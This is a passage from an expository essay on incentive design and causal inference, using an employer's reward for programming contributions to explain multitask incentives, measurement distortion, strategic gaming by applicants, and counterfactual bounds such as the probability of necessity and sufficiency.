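where the leftover terms are independent. Practice builds skill, and skill raises the test score. The employer rewards only the test score, so f = Z. Raising somebody's test score directly, for instance by leaking the questions to her, does nothing for her skill.

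An applicant can change her practice by an amount a₁ and her test score by an amount a₂. Miller and colleagues let this cost ½aᵀCa, where C is a symmetric table of numbers. Written out, the cost is

½(C₁₁a₁² + 2C₁₂a₁a₂ + C₂₂a₂²).

C₁₁ and C₂₂ determine how fast the cost of each change grows when it is made alone. C₁₂ is negative if making one change makes the other easier, and positive if it makes the other harder. For example, practising on real code might make it easier to prepare for the test, or the two might compete for the same evenings. Miller and colleagues also set the determinant C₁₁C₂₂ − C₁₂² equal to 1, which simplifies the algebra.

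The applicant wants the largest value of a₂ minus the cost. At the best choice, a small further change in either direction gains nothing, which gives two equations:

C₁₁a₁ + C₁₂a₂ = 0 and C₁₂a₁ + C₂₂a₂ = 1.

With the determinant equal to 1, the solution is a₁ = −C₁₂ and a₂ = C₁₁. Skill rises one for one with practice and doesn't respond to changes in Z, so the improvement is −C₁₂. Every applicant makes the same change, whatever features she started with.

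| C₁₁ | C₁₂ | C₂₂ | Change in practice | Change in test score | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | −0.5 | 1 | +0.5 | +1.25 | +0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| 1.25 | +0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | +1.25 | −0.5 |

When C₁₂ is −0.5, raising the test score by 1.25 takes about 0.78 units of effort without any extra practice, but only 0.625 with half a unit of practice. Applicants practise even though the employer doesn't reward it, because it makes the test score easier to raise. When C₁₂ is +0.5, practising half a unit less reduces the effort by the same amount. Applicants then stop fixing bugs to make time for test drills, and end up worse engineers than if the employer had no rule.

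All three rows share one causal model. In each row, experimentally adding a unit of practice would raise skill by one unit, and adding a unit to the test score would leave skill unchanged. So the employer could know every causal effect among practice, skill and test scores and still not know whether its rule does good or harm. The common rule of thumb that rewarding something which doesn't cause the outcome only encourages gaming is right in the middle row and wrong in the other two.

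The answer also depends on what applicants take into account. In Miller and colleagues' version, an applicant's test score ends up exactly C₁₁ higher, and the skill she gained from practice adds nothing more. Agents like those of Yan and colleagues do take such flow-on effects into account. For them, a unit of practice also raises the test score by a unit, so they maximise a₁ + a₂ minus the cost. If we give them the three cost functions in the table, their practice rises by 1.5, 1 and 0.5, and skill rises with it. The improvement in the middle row goes from zero to a full unit, and the harm in the last row disappears.

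The flow-on effect does more good when it is stronger. Yan and colleagues analyze a similar chain in which changing one feature doesn't make another harder or easier to change. They find that the ratio of practice to direct work on the proxy equals the strength of the link from skill to the proxy. If a unit of skill adds only a tenth of a unit to the test score, an applicant raises her score almost entirely by drilling for the test.

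I find Yan and colleagues' assumption more natural for a student who hears about the test two years ahead and knows that practice will raise their score. An applicant who hears about it on Monday and takes it on Friday is closer to Miller and colleagues' version. The employer cannot use any experiment on practice or on test scores to find out which kind of applicant it has.

### Measured and unmeasured work

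Miller and colleagues take from economics the idea that one activity can make another easier. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) ask how an employer should pay a worker when it can measure only some parts of the job. One of their examples is the proposal to pay American teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to give up promoting curiosity, creative thinking and good writing to drill the basic skills on the test.

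In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a teacher divides effort between basic skills, t₁, and higher-order thinking, t₂. The school sees only a noisy measure of t₁. It pays a fixed wage plus α for each unit of measured performance. B₁ and B₂ are the values to the school of slightly more effort on basic skills and on thinking. C₁₂ again describes whether effort on one makes effort on the other costlier. As long as the teacher puts some effort into both, the best rate of pay is

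α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)),

where r is the teacher's dislike of risk and σ² is the variance of the noise in the measure. The bottom line reduces α because noisy pay is a burden on a teacher who dislikes risk. The top line is the value of better basic skills less the value of the thinking that gets pushed out.

Suppose the test is perfectly reliable, so that σ² = 0, and let B₁, B₂ and C₂₂ all equal 1. If the two kinds of teaching don't interact, the best rate is 1. If they help each other, with C₁₂ = −0.5, the rate rises to 1.5, and if they compete, with C₁₂ = 0.5, it falls to 0.5. If they compete and thinking is worth three times as much as basic skills, the best rate is −0.5, so the school should pay a teacher less when her results are better. A teacher could respond by spoiling the results without any loss to herself, in which case the school does best to pay nothing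 for them, even though the test measures something valuable and measures it perfectly.

A feature experiment could supply one of these numbers, B₁. A school could estimate it roughly by adding an hour of basic skills to randomly chosen timetables and leaving the rest of the day unchanged. But keeping the rest of the day unchanged prevents the response that worries opponents of test-based pay. The school also needs B₂ and C₁₂, and this experiment can't measure either.

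In Holmstrom and Milgrom's most extreme case, a builder is renovating a house. The owner can measure whether he finishes on time, but can't measure courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. Without a bonus, the builder is content to work a certain number of hours and is willing to divide them as the owner asks, because he finds an hour of work equally demanding however he spends it. Any bonus for speed, however small, makes him stop taking care altogether, because only the time he spends on speed earns him more. If a careless job is worthless to the owner, the best contract pays a fixed price, even if the builder doesn't mind risk at all.

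Real people don't switch so completely, since the result depends on the builder being exactly indifferent between the two uses of an hour. But in his survey of research on incentives, Prendergast (1999) reports empirical support for the more general prediction that people move effort towards the tasks that earn pay and away from the rest. He adds that theory therefore predicts little performance pay in jobs that offer many chances to shift effort this way.

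Holmstrom and Milgrom cite evidence from firms' choices of contract. Electronics companies tended to employ their own salespeople rather than use independent agents when they found it hard to measure what each person sold. In fast food, franchise holders kept at least 90% of sales, while the managers of otherwise similar company-owned restaurants typically got no explicit bonus for sales or profit. Both patterns fit the theory, but they are indirect evidence because they don't show what a given manager would have neglected under a different contract.

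Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that an employer can encourage a task not only by paying for it but also by making the alternatives less attractive. It can restrict other activities, or put the easily measured tasks into one job and the rest into another. Our employer might count only contributions that a project's maintainers have reviewed and accepted. That could move the company from the world where padding is easy towards the one where it is hard, without changing the reward per contribution.

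### Distortion

A measure can be noisy or reward the wrong things, and these are separate faults. The economist George Baker made this distinction central to the theory of performance pay. His *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (1992) shows that paying people on a measure that differs from the employer's real objective will generally give them imperfect incentives, even if they don't mind risk. His *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002) describes performance measures by two numbers, their risk and their distortion.

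Distortion is a mismatch between what raises the measure and what raises value. We can picture each as an arrow. Suppose a unit of practice and a unit of padding each add 1 to an applicant's count, so the arrow for the measure is (1, 1). Practice adds ½ to the value of her skill and padding adds nothing, so the arrow for value is (½, 0). The arrows are 45 degrees apart. If they pointed the same way, anything she did to raise her count would raise the value of her skill in proportion.

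To see how much the angle reduces the gain, suppose that practising p and padding g cost the applicant (p² + g²)/2, and that the employer pays b per contribution. She chooses p = b and g = b. Her skill gains ½b in value, and her effort costs b². The net gain, ½b − b², is largest at b = ¼, where it is 1/16. If the employer could pay for practice directly, the net gain could reach 1/8. So distortion wastes half of the possible gain in this example. It also makes the best reward weaker, because every extra pound buys padding along with practice.

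The employer can face this problem even when the count has no noise, as in the example, and the correlation is high. Before the rule, nobody pads, so differences in contributions come entirely from differences in practice. The old records therefore can't show how a unit of padding changes the count, and the 45 degrees depend on that effect.

### Which kinds of effort a rule can bring about

If practice and padding both raise the count, the employer might do better by adding a second measure that practice raises and padding doesn't. Kleinberg and Raghavan work out when such a combination succeeds. In their model, an agent divides a fixed amount of effort among several activities. Each unit of effort on activity j adds αⱼᵢ to a total for feature i, and the feature's value increases with that total, possibly with diminishing returns. The designer sees only the features, and the agent wants the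 highest score.

The student from earlier can study, cheat on the test or copy homework. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 to both the test and homework marks, an hour of cheating adds 3 to the test mark alone, and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework mark alone. Studying is not the fastest way to raise either mark. If the whole grade depends on the test, the student cheats, and if it all depends on homework, he copies. But if each counts for half, an hour of studying adds 2 to the grade and an hour of cheating or copying adds only 1.5, so he studies. If the marks keep rising at these rates however many hours he spends, he will study under any weight on the test between one third and two thirds.

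The same approach stops working if cheating and copying get easier. Suppose an hour of each adds 5. The student can then replace an hour of studying with 24 minutes of cheating and 24 minutes of copying, get the same marks, and use the remaining 12 minutes to raise them further. No choice of weights can prevent this, because both marks are at least as high as they would be with studying.

Kleinberg and Raghavan turn this into a general test. For any activity, they define κ as the smallest total effort, divided in any way among the available activities, that raises every feature at least as much as one unit of that activity does. κ can't exceed 1, since a unit of the activity always matches itself. For studying, κ is 0.8 when cheating and copying add 5 an hour. When they add 3, κ is 1, because using them to replace an hour of studying would take 80 minutes, which is longer than the studying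 itself.

A *monotone* rule never lowers a score because a feature went up. If κ is below 1, no monotone rule will get the agent to put any effort into the activity. If κ equals 1, some weighted sum of the features makes it optimal to put all the effort there. The designer therefore gains nothing from more complicated monotone rules, such as bonuses for passing several thresholds at once.

The proof that a weighted sum is enough uses duality, a standard fact about optimisation problems. Duality pairs the search for the substitute that takes the least effort with a search for values to assign to the features. If no substitute takes less effort than a unit of studying, there must be values at which a unit of studying earns at least as much as a unit of anything else. Those values, adjusted for diminishing returns, are the weights the teacher needs. The student's budget and how quickly returns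 diminish affect which weights are right, but not whether such weights exist.

The test extends to mixtures of activities. If a rule can bring about one mixture of studying and asking questions in class, then for every other division of effort between the two there is a rule that brings it about. But Kleinberg and Raghavan only require the desired division to be *one* of the agent's best choices. A student who is willing to divide his time between two activities must be indifferent between them, so he may choose a different division from the one the teacher wanted.

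All of this requires the teacher to know the αs. Podimata describes an equivalent assumption across the field, that the designer generally knows what agents value and what each change costs them, and is missing only their starting features. Yan and colleagues' algorithms can discover a causal graph without exact knowledge of agents' costs, but they generally need the costs to calculate the best rules.

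A single missing activity can undo the result. Suppose that cheating and copying add 3 an hour, and the teacher sensibly gives the test and the homework equal weight. Without her knowledge, an older student sells a package of leaked test questions and finished homework. With an hour's pay from a part-time job, the student can buy enough of it to add 2.5 to each mark. Now 48 minutes of paid work raise both marks as much as an hour of studying, so κ falls to 0.8 and no monotone grading scheme will make the student study.

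The teacher could have measured the effects of studying, cheating and copying perfectly, each in its own experiment, and every number would still be correct. She would have run no experiment on the package because she had never heard of it. (Economists have studied contracts for employers who don't know everything their workers can do, and simple linear payments turn out to have advantages there as well.)

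### Rewards nobody has tried

Instead of experimenting on features, the employer could study how applicants reacted to past rewards, but the Lucas critique, discussed earlier, applies here too. People decide how to react to a policy by working out what is best for them under it, and a new policy can change the answer.

Suppose an applicant has time either to practise or to write a script that produces four padded contributions. Practising p units costs p²/2 as before, and writing the script costs 2. If the employer pays w per contribution, the best amount of practice is p = w, which gives a net gain of w²/2. The script gives a net gain of 4w − 2.

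| Reward per contribution | Net gain from practising | Net gain from the script | Choice | Rise in skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.03 | −1 | practise | 0.125 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0 | practise | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | script | 0 |

An employer that has tried the two smaller rewards will have seen skill rise in exact proportion to the reward. It will expect a reward of 1 to raise skill by 0.5, but skill won't rise at all. The employer's measurements were accurate, but they were taken when the reward was still too small to make writing the script worthwhile, even though it was already possible.

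Economists now apply Lucas's remedy by estimating what should stay the same when the policy changes, such as how much people value each option, and then calculating what those people would do under the new policy. Kline and Tamer (2024), in *Counterfactual Analysis in Empirical Games*, develop a method for cases where the data only narrow these quantities to a range, so the forecast is a set of possibilities. They apply it to airlines' decisions about which markets to serve, and ask how those decisions would change if, for example, the profits from serving a market changed.

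The employer can make the same kind of calculation. Suppose it knows that a script would produce four contributions but doesn't know F, the cost of writing one. Applicants practised when the reward was 0.5, so the script's net gain of 2 − F can't have been more than the 0.125 they got from practising, and F must be at least 1.875. At a reward of 1, applicants will write the script if 4 − F is more than the 0.5 they would get from practising, that is, if F is below 3.5.

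The trials fit both an F of 2, in which case skill would not rise, and an F of 4, in which case it would rise by 0.5. Repeating them with ten times as many applicants would not show which value is right. To find out, the employer would have to learn how much effort it takes to write a script, or try the higher reward on some applicants and measure their skill.

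## Which effects remain unknown after unlimited observation and experiment?

Suppose the employer knows exactly how much each applicant will contribute under the reward, and has ruled out hidden actions such as padding, so every contribution is real practice. Suppose it also has the records of every programmer in the country, and has run feature experiments at every level of contributions with as many people as it likes. It may still not know whether the reward will produce better engineers.

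The experiments give averages over everyone, but I(f) depends on what happens to people who start at particular levels. The employer may also want to know how many people the reward harms, which is even harder to find out.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) arranges the three kinds of causal question described earlier into layers, with observation as layer 1, intervention as layer 2 and counterfactuals as layer 3. It examines whether complete knowledge of one layer settles every question in the layer above.

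In one example, half of a group of patients take a drug. The recovery rate is 50% both among those who take it and among those who don't, and an experiment finds the same rates. Even with unlimited data of this kind, we could not determine whether a patient who took the drug and died would have lived without it.

Suppose a patient took a drug and died, and we want to know whether she would have lived without it. Let U be a fair coin flip for each patient, coming up 0 or 1. In one model, patients recover only when U = 1, whether or not they take the drug. Her U was therefore 0, and she would have died anyway. In another model, patients who take the drug recover only when U = 1, and patients who don't take it recover only when U = 0. Her U was again 0, but without the drug she would have lived. Both models produce the same records and experimental results, however many patients take part.

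The *causal hierarchy theorem* shows that this situation is normal. For almost every structural causal model, another model matches it on every observation and every experiment but differs on some counterfactual. The theorem covers models without loops, with finitely many variables that each take finitely many values. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over models has zero probability of being an exception.

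In some models, experiments show what every applicant's skill would be at every level of contributions. This happens, for example, if contributions determine skill completely, so that Y := X with no leftover term. Once people differ in how they respond, a second model usually fits the same experimental results. Roughly, the proof takes two kinds of people who respond differently and swaps their responses in a small fraction of cases, so that every experimental average stays the same but some combination of responses becomes more common.

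Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, prove a version with a different notion of "almost". They show that substantive causal inference without assumptions is possible only in a "meager" set of models, the topological term for a negligible set.

Bareinboim and colleagues warn that the theorem isn't a general impossibility result, because much of their field consists of finding modest assumptions that let researchers answer higher-layer questions from lower-layer data. The theorem also implies only that *some* counterfactual stays open, which may not be one the employer cares about. And a model can be plausible even if it has zero probability in a random draw. For example, a model in which contributing never harms anybody has zero probability, since a smooth distribution always allows for a few people who are harmed, yet an employer might have good reasons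 to believe it. So the theorem gives the employer a reason to check whether its data determine each quantity it needs.

### Moving people up from where they started

Y is now 1 if an applicant is skilled enough for the job and 0 if she isn't, and the success rate is the share of people with Y = 1. Y₁ is the outcome a person would have if her contributions were set to level 1.

Suppose first that half of programmers contribute during a year (X = 1) and half don't (X = 0). In the records, 70% of contributors and 30% of non-contributors succeed. When an experiment makes everybody contribute, 60% succeed. The employer wants to know what share of the non-contributors would succeed if a reward got them to contribute, which is E[Y₁ | X = 0]. This is a form of the effect of treatment on the treated, because it is an average over people who chose the same value of X.

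The experiment changes nothing for people who would have contributed anyway, so 70% of them still succeed. Everyone else in the experiment is a person who would not have contributed, and this gives

E[Y₁] = P(X = 1) E[Y | X = 1] + P(X = 0) E[Y₁ | X = 0],

or 0.6 = 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × E[Y₁ | X = 0]. The unknown average is 0.5. Contributing would raise the non-contributors' success rate from 30% to 50%, and the improvement over the whole population is 0.1. The calculation works whatever the confounder is, and the employer doesn't have to measure it.

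It stops working with a third level. Suppose programmers make no contributions in a year, some, or many, and call these levels 0, 1 and 2. A third of them choose each level. In the records, the success rates at the three levels are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. In the experiments, the success rate is 0.5 at every level. A reward would move everybody at level 0 up to level 1 and everybody at level 1 up to level 2, while people at level 2 would stay there. The improvement is then

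I(f) = ⅓(E[Y₁ | X = 0] − 0.2) + ⅓(E[Y₂ | X = 1] − 0.5).

The experiment at level 1 mixes people from all three starting levels. The employer knows the success rate of those who would have chosen level 1 anyway, but it knows only the sum of the other two:

E[Y₁ | X = 0] + E[Y₁ | X = 2] = 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.

In the same way, the experiment at level 2 gives E[Y₂ | X = 0] + E[Y₂ | X = 1] = 0.7. With two levels, each experiment left one unknown average in its equation, so the employer could solve for it. Now each leaves two. The three sets of answers below all fit the records and the experiments exactly. (In all of them, people moved down to level 0 do as well as they would have at their own level, which satisfies the experiment at level 0.)

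| | Level 0 moved to 1 | Level 0 moved to 2 | Level 1 moved to 2 | Level 2 moved to 1 | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributing has no effect | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Small steps up help | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | +0.13 |
| Small steps up harm | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 | −0.07 |

We can easily think of explanations for these rows. In the second, beginners might learn from making a few contributions but struggle if they have to make many, and veterans might lose skill if they have to cut back. In the third, making a few contributions might distract beginners from their courses, while making many might teach them something.

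The table shows only some of the possibilities. E[Y₁ | X = 0] can be anything from 0 to 1, and E[Y₂ | X = 1] anything from 0 to 0.7, so the improvement can lie anywhere between −0.23 and +0.33. The employer therefore can't tell whether the reward does good or harm. Running the same experiments on ten million more people wouldn't narrow the range.

The effect of a reward is always identified if the reward moves everyone to one level. If a bonus for reaching level 2 is large enough to bring everybody there, the outcome is the one in the experiment at level 2, and the improvement is E[Y₂] − E[Y] = 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. (The same is true in the two-level case, because a reward that gets non-contributors to contribute leaves everybody at level 1.) If the bonus is smaller, and therefore cheaper, but only people at level 1 find it worth pursuing, the improvement could be anything from −0.17 to +0.07.

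The employer can also get an answer by measuring the confounder. Suppose that spare time is the only thing that affects both contributions and skill, and that the employer has recorded it. People at level 0 with a lot of spare time would then do as well at level 1 as people with a lot of spare time who are already there. Writing Z for spare time, we get

E[Y₁ | X = 0] = Σ E[Y | X = 1, Z = z] P(Z = z | X = 0),

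where the sum runs over the values of z. Say that people with a lot of spare time succeed 90% of the time at every level and people with little succeed 10% of the time, and that the shares with a lot are one eighth, one half and seven eighths at levels 0, 1 and 2. This reproduces the success rates of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. It also gives 0.2 for people moved from level 0 to level 1 and 0.5 for people moved from level 1 to level 2, so the reward would achieve nothing.

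Researchers can use a causal graph to check more general conditions under which an effect on the treated reduces to ordinary causal effects. Miller and colleagues refer readers to Shpitser and Pearl's *Effects of Treatment on the Treated* (2012) for these conditions.

If we assume instead that a higher level never lowers the success rate of people from any starting level, we can conclude that the improvement in this example is exactly 0 without any data on spare time. In the experiments, every level produces the same success rate in the population as a whole, so one group could gain from a move up only if another group lost from the same move.

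### Recording people's own choice before randomising

An ordinary randomised experiment does not record the treatment level each person would have chosen. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl showed in 2015 that an experimenter can sometimes record this natural choice before assigning a level at random. In *Counterfactual Realizability* (2025), Raghavan and Bareinboim generalise this procedure and call it *counterfactual randomisation*. They call a distribution *realizable* if some sequence of physical actions can produce samples from it.

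The effect on the treated requires the level of treatment a person would have chosen and her outcome at the level she was assigned, and an experimenter can observe both. Researchers had generally thought that no experiment could sample a counterfactual distribution. Raghavan and Bareinboim quote an earlier statement of the reason, that no experiment can both give and not give the same person a treatment, but the effect on the treated doesn't require that.

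In January the employer asks each programmer how much she plans to contribute this year, records the answer, and then assigns her a level at random. The average outcome among people who planned no contributions but were assigned level 1 gives E[Y₁ | X = 0]. The average among people who planned level 1 but were assigned level 2 gives E[Y₂ | X = 1]. If these averages are 0.5 and 0.6, the improvement is +0.13, and if they are 0.1 and 0.4, it is −0.07.

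The uncertainty in the three-level example therefore came from one missing column in the experimental data, not from the limits of experimentation. This is consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem, because layer 2 contains only the results of experiments that erase people's natural choices.

Raghavan and Bareinboim also use a simulation to show that a person's natural choices can be valuable information. Each evening, a social media user decides whether to log in on her computer or her phone, and she wants to stay within a daily limit. The platform exploits her preferences. She keeps to the limit 65% of the time if she follows her inclination and 70% if she picks a device at random. If she notes her inclination and then picks the device that works best on evenings when she has it, she succeeds 75% of the time. This rises to 80% if she also logs in on a random device to see which advertisements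 appear before she decides. The simulation was built to have this kind of confounding, so the figures show what is possible rather than how large the gain usually is.

Counterfactual randomisation can also change a feature for only one of its effects. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) describes this as sending a different value to selected mechanisms while the others receive the original. In an example from Raghavan and Bareinboim, auditors test whether a speed-camera system penalises cars for their colour by editing the colour in the video, which changes the system's input without changing how fast anybody drove. An employer that relies on managers' ratings of skill could similarly show managers CVs with an edited number of contributions. Because the applicant's skill is unchanged, the employer can learn from the ratings how far the number itself impresses managers.

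The procedure depends on knowing what people would have done without the reward. A programmer may not know in January how much she will contribute by December, or if asked, she may say what she thinks the employer wants to hear. Last year's count is a good substitute only if people's habits are stable. Once the reward is in force, level 2 includes both people who would have been there anyway and people who moved up from level 1, and the employer can no longer use its records to tell them apart. An employer that wants to use natural levels therefore has to record them before it announces the rule.

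### How many people a reward helps, and how many it harms

Suppose the employer runs this better experiment and finds that small steps up help. The success rate rises from 20% to 50% for people from level 0 and from 50% to 60% for people from level 1, and I(f) is +0.13. How many people does the reward harm?

Of 100 people from level 0, 20 would succeed without the reward and 50 with it. The reward might turn 30 failures into successes and harm nobody, or it might cause those 20 to fail and 50 of the other 80 to succeed. Among 100 people from level 1, it might help 10 and harm none, or help 50 and harm 40. Over the whole population, the share harmed could be anything from zero to 20%.

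Effects that depend on the joint distribution of each person's two potential outcomes, Y₀ without a treatment and Y₁ with it, can remain unknown. There are four kinds of people: those the treatment helps (Y₀ = 0, Y₁ = 1), those it harms (Y₀ = 1, Y₁ = 0), those who succeed either way, and those who fail either way. An experiment gives two success rates, p₁ with the treatment and p₀ without. The share helped minus the share harmed equals p₁ − p₀, but both shares could be larger by the same amount without changing either rate.

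We can still put limits on them. Everybody whom the treatment helps succeeds with it and fails without it, so the share helped can't exceed p₁ or 1 − p₀. It also can't be less than p₁ − p₀. If both success rates are 0.5, the share helped lies between 0 and 0.5, and the share harmed equals the share helped. The two models of the drug lie at the ends of this range. In one, the drug affects nobody, and in the other, it saves half of the patients and kills the other half.

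The share helped has a technical name, the *probability of necessity and sufficiency*. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, derived its bounds for an investigator who has records as well as an experiment. *Causality in the Can* (2024) writes them out in full. With p for the success rate in the records, where people choose for themselves, the share helped is at least the largest of

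0, p₁ − p₀, p − p₀ and p₁ − p,

and at most the smallest of

p₁, 1 − p₀, P(X = 1, Y = 1) + P(X = 0, Y = 0), and p₁ − p₀ + P(X = 1, Y = 0) + P(X = 0, Y = 1).

The third and fourth upper limits use the records of what people did and how they fared. The treatment can't help someone who took it and failed, or someone who succeeded without it. The share of people it helps therefore can't exceed the share who took it and succeeded plus the share who went without it and failed, which is the third limit. The fourth applies the same reasoning to the people harmed and then adds the average effect.

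Records can narrow the range a great deal. Suppose half of all programmers contribute, and an experiment gives a success rate of 0.5 with and without contributing. If 80% of contributors and 20% of the others succeed in the records, the fourth limit is 0 + 0.1 + 0.1, so contributing helps at most 20% of people, instead of the 50% that the experiment alone allows. These bounds are also *sharp*, meaning that every value inside them occurs in some model that fits the data. *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation* (2026) proves that similar formulas are sharp for treatments and outcomes with any finite number of levels.

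### Assuming that nobody is harmed

*Monotonicity* is the assumption that the treatment harms nobody. If it holds, the share helped is exactly p₁ − p₀. In the employer's case, the reward then helps 30 in every 100 people from level 0 and 10 in every 100 from level 1. Tian and Pearl point out that even if the assumption is false, p₁ − p₀ is still a lower bound on the share helped.

Data can sometimes refute monotonicity, the assumption that contributing never harms anybody. If it holds, people who choose for themselves can't do better than they would if everybody contributed, or worse than if nobody did. A medical example from Bareinboim and colleagues fails this check. In their model, 25% of patients survive if everybody gets a drug and 40% survive if nobody does, which alone would suggest that the drug is simply bad. But 44% survive when doctors decide, because doctors tend to give the drug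 to the patients it helps. Together, the three figures imply that the drug saves at least 4% of patients and kills at least 19%. The true shares in the model are 7.5% and 22.5%.

Passing the check is weak evidence, though. In the earlier model where the drug kills half of all patients, survival is 50% whether patients are given the drug, denied it or allowed to choose, so the data also fit a drug that does nothing. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) recommends distinguishing claims about interventions, which experiments can typically test, from assumptions about how one person's potential outcomes are related, which the analyst has to choose and no experiment can refute.

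An employer that doesn't want to assume monotonicity can look for groups that respond differently. Suppose the overall success rate is 0.5 whether or not applicants contribute, and half the applicants are students. If contributing raises the students' success rate from 0.1 to 0.9 and lowers everybody else's from 0.9 to 0.1, it must help at least 40% of all applicants and harm at least 40%. *Causality in the Can* gives bounds that use such information, provided that the treatment doesn't affect the variables that define the groups. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) explains that partial knowledge of the causal graph can also narrow the bounds.

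Raghavan and Bareinboim prove that no experiment can reveal the joint distribution directly, as recording natural choices did for the effect on the treated. They assume that a person can go through any causal process only once. A patient who has taken a drug can't go back and not take it, and even if an antidote reverses the effect, she may have developed a tolerance in the meantime. From this they derive a test. No experiment can sample a counterfactual distribution if determining the counterfactual requires the value of any variable under two different conditions. A person's outcomes with and without the treatment therefore fail the test, while her natural choice and her outcome under an assigned level pass it because the outcome appears only once.

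*Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2026) shows that if no experiment can sample a counterfactual quantity even in principle, no causal graph will identify it from the data that experiments can produce. The employer can know every arrow in the graph and still not know how many people it harmed. The result covers methods that assume nothing about the form of the equations, so it doesn't rule out identification under assumptions like monotonicity. The paper also shows that counterfactual randomisation can tighten the bounds, even where it can't produce a single answer.

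### Evidence that comes after the outcome

Even an employer that wants to predict only an average may need the joint distribution, if people's responses depend on something that the outcome has already affected.

Suppose contributions affect skill and skill affects the score on a coding test, so that X → Y → Z, and there are no confounders. Half of contributors and half of non-contributors are skilled. The test is passed by 90% of skilled people and 10% of unskilled people, so 10% of the non-contributors who fail it are skilled. What percentage of the non-contributors who fail would have been skilled if they had contributed?

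If contributing affects nobody, the answer is 10%. If it works like the drug in the second model, contributing would have made every unskilled person skilled and every skilled person unskilled, so the answer is 90%. Experiments that set contributions, skill or both give the same results in either case.

The difference also affects I(f). Suppose nobody contributes at first. If the reward appeals only to people who would otherwise have failed the test, the improvement is between 0 and 0.4. If it appeals only to people who would otherwise have passed, the improvement is between −0.4 and 0.

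*Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim, 2026) finds the same problem in advice to people who have been turned down for something, such as a loan. In its example, an applicant needs W to be at least 1 and currently has X = 0 and W = 0.5. In one model, W is X + U, where U is a personal factor that follows a bell curve centred on zero, so her U is 0.5. Raising X to 1 gives her 1.5, and she succeeds. In the other model, the sign of U flips when X = 1, so she gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and fails again. Because the bell curve is symmetrical, no observation or experiment on X can show which model is correct. She therefore can't learn from such data whether raising X would help her.

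An employer planning for the future can often ask an easier question. It can test people in January, randomly assign half of those who fail the test to contribute during the spring, and measure everyone's skill in the summer. Because the employer defined the group beforehand, this is an ordinary experiment, and it shows how much contributing helps people who have failed the test. It doesn't show whether they would have been skilled in January if they had contributed the year before. A designer deciding whether to introduce a reward usually needs the effect measured in the summer. The unanswerable question arises only because the model has a single date for contributions, skill and test scores.

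Plečko and colleagues also argue that the exact counterfactual may be the wrong target for practical advice, since people's circumstances change between attempts. In one of their examples, an exam score is twice the student's ability plus sleep minus stress, with 1 added for attending office hours, and the pass mark is 1. A student who skipped office hours scored 0. If she had attended and nothing else had been different, she would have scored 1 and passed. At the second attempt, her ability is the same but her sleep and stress are new, and her chance of passing is only one half.

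Two attempts by the same person show both her potential outcomes only if nothing relevant changed in between except her contributions. If a programmer fails in January and succeeds in the summer, the reason may be her contributions, a good night's sleep or a new colleague. Plečko and colleagues develop methods for learning from such before-and-after data, including a test that can reject their main assumption about how the two attempts are related. All of their methods assume no hidden confounders.

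### Which aims need more than averages

What the employer must find out depends on what it wants from the reward.

| The designer wants to know | What it needs | Data that can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| the success rate if everybody reaches the same level | an average over everybody | an ordinary experiment |
| the improvement when people move from different levels to different levels | an average for each starting level | an experiment that records natural levels first |
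| whether a group, such as people with children, gains or loses | an average for that group | an experiment that records the group first |
| how many people the reward helps and how many it harms | the joint distribution | bounds, or an assumption such as monotonicity |
| whether a particular person failed because of the reward | the joint distribution | bounds, or an assumption such as monotonicity |

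A company that only wants to fill its engineering posts needs nothing below the second row. If the reward raises the number of skilled people from 20 in every 100 to 50, the company gets the same number of engineers whether the reward helped 30 people and harmed nobody or helped 50 and harmed 20. Averages are also enough for some aims that seem to be about individuals. A school that wants as few pupils as possible to fall below a minimum standard can compare the share below it with and without the reward. It doesn't need to know whether the same pupils fall below the standard in both cases.

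The joint distribution matters to a designer that has obligations to each person. A school may have promised that a new scheme will leave hardly anyone worse off, and an insurer may have to compensate customers whom its programme made ill. To decide on compensation, the insurer needs to know the chance that a customer who joined the programme and fell ill would have stayed well without it, a version of the *probability of necessity*. For a patient who took the drug and died, the chance of having lived without it was zero in one of the two models and 100% in the other. A designer that wants to pay only people who would succeed with a reward but fail without one faces the same uncertainty about whom to choose.

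An experimenter can measure the effect on people who start at a given level by recording their natural choice, but data can only bound the number of people harmed. Among the people who started at level 0, for example, the success rate rose from 20% to 50%, so the reward can't have harmed more than 20% of them. Some critics regard claims about what would have happened to a particular person as unscientific, because nobody can check them. Raghavan and Bareinboim quote the statistician Philip Dawid, who wrote that we can never observe counterfactuals or test modelling assumptions about them. His objection is too strong for the effect on people who start at a given level, but much closer to the truth for the number harmed.

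## What can be learned when the true outcome is never measured?

Up to now, the employer could measure people's skill whenever it needed to, but many designers never measure the outcome they care about. Suppose the employer's only evidence of skill is a coding test that applicants take at home. While the test doesn't count, nobody has a reason to cheat, so each applicant's score equals her skill. Once it counts, her score is her skill plus whatever she gains by gaming, for instance by getting a friend to help.

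The employer runs a *rule experiment*, which means that it assigns the scoring rule at random. It tells half of ten thousand applicants in advance that the test will count, and the other half that it won't. The first half average 70 points and the second half 60. The reward therefore raised scores by 10 points, and no confounder can explain the difference. But the 10 points could have come about in any of these ways:

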